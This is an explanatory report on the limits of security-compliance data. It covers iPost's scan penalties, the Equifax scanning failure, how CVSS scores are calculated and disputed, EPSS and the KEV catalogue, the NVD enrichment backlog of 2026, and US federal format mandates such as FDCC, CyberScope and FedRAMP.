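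iPost dealt with this better than many systems would have. When a scan missed a machine, iPost kept the previous detailed results for a time, so known flaws did not disappear at once. When those results became too old to be useful, it deleted them and charged the machine for the missing scan. The department described this as measuring "the risk of the unknown". It is a sound idea, because otherwise the easiest way to get a clean record is to avoid the scan.

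The weakness was the small penalty for missing scans. A machine that had gone 15 days without a scan for flaws drew 5 points, while the worst flaw the scanner could find drew 10. Once the old results had gone, a machine with one such flaw could score half as much unscanned as scanned. A missing critical patch also drew 10, but iPost got its patch data from SMS, so avoiding the scanner would not have removed those points.

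This advantage did not last long for a machine with a single flaw. After 30 days, the machine would also be penalized for its missing settings scan, which brought the total to 12. But a machine with two flaws of the highest severity would score 20 if the scanner found them, and the penalties for missing both scans would take about ten weeks to reach 20. Any failed settings that the scanner would have found would widen the gap.

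The other penalties for missing data were far higher. An SMS agent that stopped reporting properly drew at least 100 points once the grace period ended, ten times the penalty for a missing critical patch. A user account with no recorded date for its last password change drew 200. The department evidently understood that missing data should be penalized more heavily than bad data, but it did not apply this to the scanner, and its records contained no explanation for the difference. Minutes of the working groups that chose the points did not show how far the groups had considered threats, likely damage or the chance of an attack, and officials acknowledged that they had not fully done so.

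GAO reported no case of an administrator avoiding scans on purpose. The incentive still mattered, because an honest administrator with limited time would gain less from fixing a broken scan than the risk justified. A machine outside the scanner's address range could still have a working SMS agent, so the larger penalty would not apply.

Raising the penalty for missed scans would have punished some sites for a slow network. Results from some parts of the world took up to three days to reach iPost, and at six of the 15 sites many machines received penalty points for missing scans that had in fact taken place. The department needed reliable records of which machines it had scanned before it could penalize missed scans heavily.

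### The department's reply to GAO

GAO made seven recommendations. The department accepted two, partly accepted two and rejected three. Nextgov's *State defends security system against GAO* (2011) reported that officials conceded the system was imperfect but thought some of the recommendations went too far.

State Department officials mainly argued that complete coverage is "impossible and impracticable". Federal policy called for security in proportion to risk, and iPost was meant to put the most dangerous problems first. GAO answered that it had not asked for complete coverage, but objected to treating iPost as a full picture of the department's risks when iPost scored only Windows machines and a limited set of controls.

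GAO and the department disagreed more sharply about paperwork. GAO wanted the department to document how it checked iPost's data and to use the results to update OpenNet's security plan and its list of planned repairs. The department replied that the security reports it produced every three years had been out of date before anyone could print them, and that more documents would bring back the "paper compliance" that iPost was supposed to replace. The plans of 1989 lend this objection some support.

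But the department's records show why some of the documentation was necessary. On one iPost screen, a failed settings check scored between 0.43 and 0.9. On another, the range was 0.862 to 4.31, and in the official scoring guide it was 0.006 to 0.8. The department had not tested whether the software applied the published rules. Exceptions could last for a year or more, yet the department had not recorded plans for fixing the underlying problems, so it could lose track of why it had tolerated a flaw that was still there.

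Outsiders could not easily check the scores against the raw data either. GAO obtained raw scanner output for three financial centres and tried to compare it with iPost, but gave up because the formatting was inconsistent. iPost also overwrote or deleted the detailed results of earlier scans, so its users could not see whether coverage was improving over time. The department was starting to keep detailed results from two or three scans, partly so that sites could see what had changed.

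By the 2015 fiscal year, the department had carried out two of the recommendations, those for a continuous monitoring strategy and a report identifying sites with low grades. GAO closed the other five as not implemented. For some of these, the department said it had suitable procedures, such as daily checks that scans had finished, but did not give GAO enough evidence to confirm them.

### The flaw that Equifax's scan missed

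iPost's scanners also failed on machines they did reach. Officials told GAO that some tools did not check every setting they were supposed to, and that one vendor did not consistently update its scanner to look for newly listed flaws. A scanner with an old list will give a machine a clean result for any flaw that is not on it.

In 2017, attackers breached the credit-reporting company Equifax through a software flaw it had missed. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) reconstructed the events from company documents and interviews, without independently testing Equifax's security. On 8 March, the US government's computer emergency team warned that a flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building web applications, let attackers run commands on a server. Two days later, unknown attackers scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on a website where people disputed errors in their credit reports.

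Equifax also had two chances to find it. It forwarded the warning to more than 400 administrators, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which later sued the company. Company policy required the responsible staff to install the patch within 48 hours. But the distribution list was out of date, and the people responsible for patching the dispute website never got the message.

About a week after the warning, Equifax scanned its network for vulnerable copies of Struts. The scan should have detected the one on the dispute website, but it did not. According to the FTC's complaint, the company had configured the scanner improperly. Attackers began taking data in May and continued for about 76 days. They reached 51 databases, 48 of them unrelated to the website, and obtained personal information on at least 145.5 million people in the United States.

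The breach had other causes besides the scan. Equifax had not separated its databases from one another, and one of them contained unencrypted usernames and passwords for others. Still, if the March scan had found the vulnerability, the company would have had about two months to install the patch before the theft began.

A second safeguard had also failed. Equifax had a device to inspect network traffic for signs of an attack, but a digital certificate it needed had expired months earlier, so encrypted traffic, including the attackers', passed through uninspected. In July an administrator doing routine checks noticed the problem and replaced the certificate, and signs of the intrusion appeared once inspection resumed. Equifax discovered the breach because someone checked whether the device was working. The months without alerts had not shown that the network was safe.

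### Finding each kind of gap

A better result format would help with only some of these failures. XCCDF's "error" and "not checked" results are useful when a tool detects that it could not finish. A misconfigured scanner may finish normally and report no findings, so its record looks the same as one from a machine without the flaw.

| Gap | What the record contains | How someone could find the gap |
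|---|---|---|
| The machine is not on the list | Nothing | Compare the list with an independent source, such as purchase records or network traffic |
| The scan did not reach the machine | An old result or a missing one, or a "not scanned" entry if the format allows it | Compare each scan with the list, and check the dates |
| The scan missed the flaw | A clean result | Run the same scan on a machine known to have the flaw, or look for the flaw by another method |

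More frequent scanning mainly helps with machines that were switched off or unavailable the first time, and it does not help with a router that nobody has listed. If Equifax had repeated its March scan every day with the same configuration, it would probably have kept getting clean results while the flaw remained on the website.

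## Severity scores and the database that keeps them current

A scanner can only look for flaws that somebody has described, and an administrator with hundreds of results has to decide which to repair first. Many organisations rely on NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for both finding flaws and prioritising repairs. It combines CVE entries with CVSS scores and the names of the affected products.

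### How CVSS arrives at 9.8

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit organisation, owns CVSS. A scorer answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a number. The table shows the questions in version 3.1, from 2019, and the value assigned to each answer. The values come from *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022). The last column describes a flaw that lets an attacker take over a server from the internet without logging in.

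| Question | Possible answers | This flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network 0.85, local network 0.62, on the machine 0.55, physically present 0.2 | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need first? | None 0.85, user 0.62, administrator 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Does another person have to do something? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 | 0.85 |
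| Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component's security authority ("scope")? | No, yes | No |
| How much confidentiality, integrity and availability is lost? (three questions) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | 0.56 each |

FIRST's formula first works out the damage, then the ease of attack, and adds them:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
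- Base score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

If the damage can spread, a longer formula applies, with a term raised to the 15th power. Scores from 9.0 count as "critical", from 7.0 as "high", from 4.0 as "medium", and any lower score above zero as "low". The scorer publishes the eight answers along with the number, in a short string called a vector. This is useful because a reader who disagrees with one answer can change it and recalculate the score.

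### Adjusting the score to a particular system

The base score is the same for everyone, so it doesn't reflect what a particular server is used for. A flaw that only lets an attacker copy every file on a server and an equally easy-to-exploit flaw that only lets the attacker crash it can both score 7.5. For a database of medical records, the flaw that exposes the files is usually far worse.

CVSS has optional environmental metrics for this. The user rates how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter on the system, and each rating multiplies the matching damage value by 1.5, 1 or 0.5. The user can also change any of the eight answers to fit local conditions. If secrecy matters greatly for the medical database and downtime hardly matters, the copying flaw rises to 9.3 and the crashing flaw falls to 5.7. The 9.8 flaw falls to 6.9, or "medium", on a test server that holds nothing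 important and that attackers can reach only from the local network.

Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A* advises organisations to treat the adjusted score as final and set their priorities by it, but many do not. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who score flaws with CVSS. Only 55 per cent used either the environmental score or the other optional score, which covers changes over time such as the release of a patch. Seventy per cent wanted to adapt the base score in at least one of these ways, but their workplaces decided whether they could. The respondents were volunteers who already worked with CVSS, so use among organisations generally is probably lower.

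Effort is a likely reason. The base score comes ready-made in a data feed, while an environmental score requires someone to know what each system does and who can reach it. The respondents took a median of five minutes per assessment. At that rate, 1,000 flaws would take about 83 hours, and the same flaw may need a different score on each kind of system.

FIRST released version 4.0 in 2023. It drops the question about scope, asks separately about damage to the flawed system and to other systems, and replaces the formula with a lookup table, in which experts ranked 270 groups of answers by severity. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, assumes the worst case for any threat or environmental answer that the user leaves out. In version 3.1, a user who did not say how much a system's data mattered got the middle value. The new default is safer for a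 single system, but it pushes scores towards the top of the scale when users skip those questions. Supplemental metrics add information about a flaw without changing its score.

### How far trained scorers disagree

Wunder and colleagues asked each respondent to score four flaws from a set of eight. In one, an attacker plants malicious code on a web page and the code runs when somebody visits it. FIRST's examples treat the visit as an action by another person, but only 58 per cent of scorers did. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70 per cent placed the attacker on the network and 30 per cent on the machine. One respondent compared asking ten people the question about scope to getting "10 coin tosses", and answers to it split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws where the researchers examined it.

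A single answer can change a flaw's severity label. If a scorer decides that exploiting the 9.8 flaw requires another person's help, its score drops to 8.8 and its label changes from "critical" to "high".

Nine months later, 59 of the respondents rescored two of the flaws they had rated, and 68 per cent of them changed the severity rating of at least one. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30 per cent of respondents had never opened them.

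These figures probably overstate everyday disagreement. The researchers chose questions that experts had described as difficult, and two of the four flaws in the repeat test were weaknesses that cannot cause harm by themselves, such as a server revealing which software version it runs. But the main set also included some of the most common types of flaw, and earlier studies also found disagreement. Wunder and colleagues cite a survey by Holm and Afridi in which 38 per cent of ratings under version 2 differed in severity from the NVD's, and a study by Allodi and colleagues in which even security experts gave a wide range of scores. Most respondents still found CVSS useful. One liked it for its questions but disliked the scoring.

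### Whether the formula has any justification

Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published critiques of CVSS in 2018 and 2021. They pointed out that its answers are ordered categories, such as "low" and "high", and that the specification never justifies turning them into numbers that can be multiplied and added. They compared this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". They also objected that organisations use the base score to measure risk, although FIRST describes it as a measure of severity, and that the score does not account for threats to life when the flaw is in a medical device.

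For example, the table assigns 0.62 both to attacks that require the attacker to be on the local network and to attacks that need another person's help. Either requirement lowers the 9.8 flaw's score to 8.8. The two obstacles may be about equally serious, but the specification gives no evidence that they are.

The numbers look arbitrary because FIRST fitted them to severity labels. In 2014 and 2015, its CVSS group described a set of real flaws using the eight answers and gave each flaw a severity label. It then hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced the labels. The mathematicians could not match every label, so the specification allows a score to fall outside its intended band by up to 0.5 points.

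Spring then helped test the equation as second author of the report by Mell and colleagues. Twelve experts from the CVSS group judged which vector in each pair was more severe. The 66 vectors in the test accounted for 90 per cent of the flaws in the NVD. Software combined the twelve rankings by vote, then found the scores closest to CVSS that fitted the combined ranking. These differed from the CVSS scores by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, and 65 of the 66 vectors fell in the right severity band.

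This is a good answer to the charge that the formula produces nonsense, because it shows that the scores closely match the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS. It cannot show that those opinions predict which flaws will do harm. Mell and colleagues agree with Spring's group that the arithmetic is invalid in most cases, and defend it only for ranking flaws by severity. Organisations often use the scores for more than ranking, as the State Department did when it cubed them and added them up.

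### Finding the flaws that attackers use

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in each CVE entry within the next 30 days. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) report in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* that a machine-learning model calculates this from data such as the vendor, the age of the flaw, online mentions, available attack code and the CVSS answers. FIRST publishes the scores but not the model or its underlying data, so outsiders can check the predictions only against what attackers later do.

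EPSS did very well in its developers' own test. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) compares an organisation that repairs every flaw with a CVSS score of 9.1 or more with one that repairs the same number of flaws chosen using EPSS. The organisation using EPSS would have repaired 90.4 per cent of the exploited flaws, and the one using CVSS 33.5 per cent. To repair about 82 per cent of the exploited flaws, an organisation would have had to repair 58.1 per cent of all flaws using CVSS, compared with 7.3 per cent using EPSS.

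In a later, harder outside test, *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the scores that each entry had 30 days after publication. They used each method to select 5 per cent of the entries, then counted how many of the selected flaws appeared within the next 180 days in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains.

| Test | Method | Exploited flaws it caught | Share of its choices that were exploited |
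|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2023 | CVSS, 9.1 or more | 33.5 per cent | 6.1 per cent |
| | EPSS version 3 | 90.4 per cent | 24.1 per cent |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, entries from March to December 2025 | CVSS | 5 of 40 | 0.26 per cent |
| | EPSS version 4 | 16 of 40 | 0.83 per cent |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, entries from January to March 2026 | CVSS | 4 of 11 | 0.53 per cent |
| | EPSS version 4 | 3 of 11 | 0.40 per cent |

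The two tests are not directly comparable. Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws that CISA had already listed by day 30, which removed many of the easiest cases. They also looked much further ahead than EPSS's 30-day prediction window. FIRST has since released a fifth version of EPSS. Still, more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were on neither method's list, so an organisation following either one would have missed most of them.

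CVSS scores also produced too many ties to settle which entries to select. For the 2025 entries, there were 1,919 places. Only 241 entries scored above 9.8, and 3,743 tied at 9.8 for the remaining 1,678 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the tie by publication date. Even the best possible tie-break would have caught only 9 of the 40 exploited flaws, so EPSS clearly did better that year. For early 2026, a different tie-break could have reversed which system did better, and with only 11 exploited flaws the comparison is weak evidence.

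CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue only after it knows that someone has exploited it, so an entry is strong evidence but comes too late for the first victims. In the 2025 data, CISA had listed 92 flaws by 30 days after publication and added the other 40 over the next 180 days. Checking the catalogue at day 30 would therefore have identified about 70 per cent of them without any scoring. These figures exclude flaws that attackers use but CISA has not confirmed.

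Spring and colleagues proposed a third approach, a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The user answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how exposed the system is, and the answers lead to an action such as "defer" or "immediate". SSVC keeps more of the judgement visible than a score does because it involves no arithmetic. It is harder to test against a list of exploited flaws, since two organisations can rightly reach different decisions about the same flaw.

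CISA's directive BOD 26-04, from June 2026, applies similar reasoning to US federal agencies. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the repair deadline depends on four factors: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. The CVSS score is not one of these factors. In the worst case, the agency has three days to repair the flaw and must also look for signs that attackers have already got in.

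### When a score becomes a pass mark

A severity estimate becomes a pass mark when a rule attaches consequences to a particular value. Under payment-card industry rules, for example, an external security scan generally fails if it finds a flaw scored 4.0 or higher. Such a rule is easy to automate and audit, but it makes the difference between 3.9 and 4.0 matter more than the formula can support, because the specification allows for an error of 0.5.

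Raising the cut-off does not help much with choosing the right flaws. In a sample analysed in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019), attackers had used about 4 per cent of the flaws.

| Repair every flaw scored | Share of repaired flaws that attackers used | Share of exploited flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 8.2 per cent | 48.9 per cent |
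| 9 or more | 8.5 per cent | 25.0 per cent |
| 10 | 9.5 per cent | 14.9 per cent |

A flaw scored 8 or more was about twice as likely as the average flaw to have been exploited, but above 8, a higher score made very little difference to that likelihood. An organisation that raised its cut-off for fixing flaws from 8 to 10 would do about a quarter of the work and leave 85 per cent of the exploited flaws in place, yet its record might still show full compliance.

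A flaw can fall below a severity cut-off even as its estimated probability of exploitation rises, as happened in one case from 2025. A week after its publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a score of 9.9 from an organisation other than NIST. By day 30 the NVD had added its own score of 8.8, which Martinuz and Ceravolo's method used instead, so the flaw dropped off their CVSS list. Over the same period, its EPSS probability rose from 3.5 to 63.8 per cent. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue in March 2026.

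These studies calculate what would happen if a team followed a cut-off strictly. They don't directly measure what repair teams do, and real teams may use their own judgement or other data. There is less evidence of distorted behaviour. One of Wunder's respondents decided first that a weakness was minor, then claimed that an attacker would need physical access because that was the way to get a "low" score. The score had no consequences, and the respondent may have been right about the severity. A vendor that would fail an audit at 4.0 has a stronger reason to work backwards from the score it wants.

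Cut-offs also affect who finds out about a flaw. Since 26 October 2026, the open-source project curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public and handled only high and critical ones in private. Cornelißen reports that more than 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below "high". The project's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, expects more people to help with flaws they can see. The cut-off is sensible for a small project with too many reports, but a flaw rated too low becomes public before anyone has fixed it.

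### How the NVD completes an entry

Until 2026, an entry normally went through these steps:

1. Someone reports a flaw to a CVE Numbering Authority, such as the software's vendor or a national security agency.
2. The authority assigns a CVE identifier and publishes a description. As *On NVD Users' Attitudes, Experiences, Hopes and Hurdles* (2024) explains, the description must name the affected product and version. The authority may also give a severity score.
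3. The NVD copies the entry automatically, usually within about an hour, according to Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*.
4. A NIST analyst adds a CVSS score, a code for the type of weakness, and the standard CPE names of the affected products. NIST calls this step enrichment.
5. The NVD publishes the completed entry on its website and in data feeds, which security tools download.
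6. If somebody later changes the entry, an analyst looks at it again.

Enrichment turns a paragraph written for people into fields that software can use. It also gave each flaw a second severity assessment from someone other than the vendor.

### The backlog and the decision of April 2026

NIST's analysts built up a large backlog in early 2024. They completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263 per cent since 2020. The Hacker News (2026) reported an estimate by the security company VulnCheck that NIST had enriched only 14,000 of the flaws with 2025 identifiers, or about 32 per cent. Both figures could be right if much of the work in 2025 was on older entries.

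On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to enrich every entry. It now prioritises flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software that the federal government uses, and in critical software, such as programs that run with special privileges. It still lists all other flaws but marks them "Not Scheduled". It has also given that label to the whole backlog of entries published before 1 March 2026, which contained no KEV entries because NIST had always dealt with those first. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular entry, and NIST will consider the request as resources allow.

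NIST also stopped routinely adding its own score when the numbering authority has already provided one, and it now reviews a changed entry only if the change materially affects the data. Both decisions save work but make errors harder to notice. If a vendor underrates a flaw in its own product, there may no longer be a second score to compare it with.

Outside scores had already become essential, however. Thirty days after publication, only 19.6 per cent of the 2025 entries in Martinuz and Ceravolo's study relied on a score from NIST, while 62.8 per cent had one from another source and 17.6 per cent had no usable score. Losing NIST's second opinion is a real drawback, but ignoring the outside scores would have been worse. When the researchers left them out, the CVSS method caught only one of the 40 exploited flaws instead of five.

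The decision was hard to avoid, and it soon looked modest as new flaws multiplied. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In the spring, a Cisco engineer's forecast of 70,135 for the year had been among the higher estimates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. At its record 2025 pace, NIST would need well over two years to enrich the entries from those ten and a half months.

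VulnCheck found that the share of exploited flaws had stayed at about 1.4 per cent, or 1,363 flaws for 2026. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as exploitation. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google's researchers counted only 141 exploited flaws among those disclosed from January to August, already more than their total of 127 for 2025. On either count, nearly all new flaws can wait. But attackers are exploiting the rest sooner. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

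If a flaw meets only NIST's first criterion, being listed in the KEV catalogue, NIST will complete its entry after the attacks have begun. The other two criteria can bring an entry forward sooner, but they reflect the needs of the US government. Flaws in a hospital's specialist software may therefore be near the back of the queue.

Entries can also go stale after enrichment. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found that in February 2026 the NVD labelled 94,568 of its 332,207 entries "Deferred", meaning that it gave them no priority for further work. NIST has since moved those it deferred in 2025 to a new category, "Modified After Enrichment", so users can now tell that an analyst once completed the entry and that somebody has changed it since. Both new labels show what NIST has not done, much like "not checked" in an XCCDF result, but they help only if the user's software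 displays them.

### How a missing product name hides a flaw

Many security tools look for known flaws by matching names. Suppose all 400 laptops in the office have the same image viewer installed. The tool lists the installed programs, converts each name and version to CPE form, and searches its copy of the NVD for flaws listed under that product name. If it finds a flaw, it reports it for all 400 laptops.

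Now suppose a researcher discovers a serious flaw in the image viewer, and the NVD marks the entry "Not Scheduled". The description names the program, so a reader can see that the laptops are affected. But the field for product names is empty. The tool searches that field, finds no match and reports no flaws in the image viewer. It cannot mark the flaw "unknown" or "not checked", because it never creates a check for it.

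A missing severity score can hide a flaw in a similar way. If an administrator filters for flaws scored 7.0 or higher, an entry without a score may be left out along with the low-scoring ones. Six of the 40 exploited flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 data had no usable CVSS score at day 30.

Some scanners avoid this dependence on the NVD by taking product names from vendors or commercial databases. Others, such as the open-source scanner Nuclei, test for a flaw directly by sending requests to a web server, using a template for each test. These tools also have gaps, because somebody has to supply the names or write the templates. A name-matching tool could also search the descriptions for the names of installed programs and report possible matches as "unknown". This would produce false alarms, but an administrator could at least look into them. A simpler improvement would be to print the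 date of the vulnerability data on each report, with the number of recent entries without product names.

Governments and researchers are also working on the supply of data. In September 2026, CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE entries (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). In August, NIST asked the public how it should modernise the NVD and make more use of automation. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) proposes training small AI models to work out the eight CVSS answers and the type of weakness from the description alone. The researchers train on older entries and test on newer ones, so that a model cannot score well by having seen near-copies of the test cases. Such a model could fill empty score fields quickly and would probably answer more consistently than people do.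 But it learns from NVD scores, so on questions that split human scorers 60 to 40, closely matching the NVD would not show that its answer was right.

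## What happened when governments required the formats

Since 2007 the US government has repeatedly ordered its agencies or their suppliers to file security records in a set format. This section compares four of these mandates by who had to file, who read the records, how much the mandate cost and what changed.

| Mandate | Who had to file | Intended readers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Windows settings, 2007 | Federal agencies | The White House budget office and NIST | No major agency applied every setting |
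| Monthly security data, from 2011 | Federal agencies | The budget office and the Department of Homeland Security | Faster reporting, but gaps in the underlying data |
| Machine-readable FedRAMP packages, proposed in 2026 | Cloud companies | FedRAMP and the agencies that use the services | Main deadlines moved to 2027 |
| Attestations from software suppliers, 2022 | Software companies | The agencies that buy the software | Withdrawn in January 2026 |

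### One set of Windows settings for every agency

In March 2007 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to apply one set of security settings to all their Windows XP and Vista desktops and laptops by February 2008. The first full version of this Federal Desktop Core Configuration had 674 settings, and agencies had to check them with a SCAP tool that NIST had validated. OMB wanted better security and lower costs, since technicians could solve a problem once and apply the fix to every machine.

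The timetable was unrealistic. Agencies had to submit their plans by 1 May 2007, about three months before they learned what the settings were. By 31 March 2008 they had to send NIST a list of their exceptions and the output of a validated tool. NIST had validated only one tool in time, and one agency found that it could not produce the required reports.

OMB seems to have made little use of the plans. GAO audited the mandate at 24 major agencies and obtained 19 plans, eight of which did not cover all seven required topics. Only one agency with an incomplete plan said OMB had asked for changes. OMB could not confirm whether the agencies had filed on time, because the information was in the previous administration's archives. The 2008 reports to NIST were more useful and, together with other feedback from agencies, led OMB to drop 40 settings.

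By September 2009, 19 months after the deadline, none of the 24 agencies had applied every setting to every computer. Eleven had finished applying their own reduced set of settings, eleven were still working on theirs, and two could not supply enough data to show their progress. GAO obtained lists of exceptions from 23 agencies, and every list included settings weaker than the standard.

| Settings weaker than the standard | Number of agencies |
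|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 8 |
| 10 to 19 | 4 |
| 20 to 39 | 5 |
| 40 to 75 | 3 |
| 76 to 130 | 3 |

Agencies had practical reasons for many exceptions. Some of the prescribed settings broke custom programs, interfered with network printing or blocked legitimate government websites. Seven agencies had also made some settings stricter than the standard. But 11 agencies had lowered the minimum password length, and 21 had an exception to the rule on approved encryption methods.

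OMB required a designated official to approve the exceptions, but eight agencies had no policy for this. OMB's guidance was unclear about when an exception was acceptable and whether it could be permanent. OMB officials told GAO that full compliance meant applying every setting, while some agencies thought applying 85 to 95 per cent of them was enough.

Agencies that approved exceptions one at a time could also miss their combined effect. GAO gave the example of a computer that accepts short passwords, lets many users connect over the network and has wireless switched on. An official might tolerate any one of these settings, but together they make it much easier for an intruder to get in. Many agencies described no process for assessing such combinations.

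Fifteen agencies had bought and deployed a validated tool, six had not, and three had done so only in some of their offices. Some agencies scanned every computer on their network, while others scanned only test machines. Scans ranged from weekly to annual, partly because agencies without a central tool had to scan up to tens of thousands of computers individually. Some tools also reported failures on computers whose settings were stricter than the standard required.

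Most agencies could not estimate the time and labour they had spent. Several gave figures for implementation and tools that ranged from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars. One official expected the power-saving settings alone to save his agency $10 million to $15 million a year.

Officials at two agencies also credited the settings with protecting their computers from recent malicious software, and ten agencies reported better security or more awareness of it. Administrators could install patches faster because they had fewer configurations to test. These benefits are plausible because the settings restricted what users could install, and malicious software often relies on a user's permissions. But neither OMB nor the agencies had developed measures of whether the settings reduced risks or costs, so the evidence is mainly what officials told GAO.

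Outside tests showed that agencies had both under-reported and over-reported their compliance. The General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for the government, tested computers at three agencies in the winter of 2008–09. All three had implemented more of the policy than they had reported, so some of the misreporting was probably due to poor information rather than a wish to look good. But at the Department of the Interior, the inspector general found average compliance of only 68 per cent in the summer of 2009, and 323 further exceptions that had not gone through the department's approval process.

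By 2012, the United States Government Configuration Baseline had replaced the 2007 settings. GAO eventually closed all six of its recommendations to OMB as "implemented". It gave the same status to its recommendation that Interior finish applying its baseline, after verifying in 2013 that the department had applied 73 per cent of the recommended settings. The status alone does not show that about a quarter of the settings were still missing.

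### Monthly data feeds

A 2002 law requires agencies to report on their security every year and their inspectors general to evaluate it. In 2009 GAO recommended that agencies, which reported mainly on compliance, also report on how well their security worked. In April 2010 OMB's memorandum M-10-15 moved the reporting to an online system called CyberScope. From January 2011 agencies had to send it data from their security tools every month. OMB and the Department of Homeland Security could then follow changes during the year instead of waiting for an annual report.

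More frequent reporting did not ensure that agencies fixed problems. In 2013 the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services reported that their departments had not fully applied the successor Windows settings or documented all their exceptions. Defense's inspector general found no comprehensive audit of the settings to draw on. The Interior Department still had not given all its offices a validated scanning tool and blamed a lack of money.

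The Department of Homeland Security later helped agencies obtain tools and dashboards through its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme. When GAO examined three agencies in 2020, officials said the programme had made them more aware of what was on their networks. But the tools did not count hardware accurately, partly because contractors had not always given each device a unique identifier. This made the dashboards a poor basis for any decision that depended on how many machines a network had. The agencies also did not consistently compare their settings with federal benchmarks.

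### OSCAL and the proposal of January 2026

FedRAMP certifies that a cloud service has completed a standard assessment, and each agency then decides whether to accept the risk of using it. Under the older process, Rev5, someone at the cloud company writes an account of how it meets each security control, and someone else reads it. NIST and FedRAMP began developing OSCAL in 2016 to turn these accounts into structured data. In 2025 FedRAMP processed more than 100 Rev5 authorisations, none of which were submitted using OSCAL.

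FedRAMP called this a "chicken or the egg problem". Agencies had no machine-readable packages to process, and companies had little reason to produce packages that no agency could use. RFC-0024, the January 2026 proposal, would have required companies to produce the packages first. It acknowledged that agencies might initially use the data only to generate traditional documents.

Companies would not have had to use OSCAL. Five or more certified companies could agree on a public format of their own, and FedRAMP would remove any format that no company had adopted within a year. But a company that did not switch to some approved format would eventually lose its certification.

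Most public comments expressed deep concern about the complexity of the change, and nearly all asked for more time. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (March 2026) therefore postponed the deadlines and limited the full requirement to Class D, formerly the "high" level.

The final rules, released on 24 June 2026, extended structured data to more companies but simplified the format. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, companies will replace their Word and Excel templates with simpler files in JSON, a common text format for structured data. OSCAL is optional in some cases. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) sets out the rules for the main document, which replaces the old security plan.

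| | January proposal | March outcome | Final rules for the main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Rev5 applicants | From 30 September 2026 | From 1 January 2027, or 1 May 2027 for Class D | From 1 January 2027 |
| Existing Rev5 services | At the next annual assessment after 30 September 2026 | By the next annual assessment after 1 November 2027 | At the first independent assessment started after 1 August 2027 |
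| Format | OSCAL or another approved machine-readable format | Fully machine-readable for Class D, mostly semi-structured text for the rest | JSON and a human-readable version for Classes B, C and D |

The mandate therefore did not take effect on its original deadline of 30 September 2026. FedRAMP (2026) has no entry for that day in its public change log.

The rules for managing vulnerabilities now become compulsory first, on 7 December 2026. Schellman's *The FedRAMP Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a guide by a firm that assesses cloud companies, attributes the early date to BOD 26-04, the CISA directive that also sets repair deadlines for agencies. Companies must report open flaws at least monthly in a set JSON structure. They grade each flaw by whether attackers can reach it from the internet and are likely to exploit it, and by how badly it could affect customers. If a flaw is still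 open after 192 days, the company must label it "accepted" and justify leaving it. Schellman considers this approach better than chasing every flaw with a high CVSS score.

For new Rev5 applicants, the JSON requirement will apply for little more than five months, because FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027. Existing certifications will remain active until at least the end of 2028. A company might reasonably hesitate to rebuild its documents for a process that is about to close, although FedRAMP says the work will make it easier to move to its replacement, 20x.

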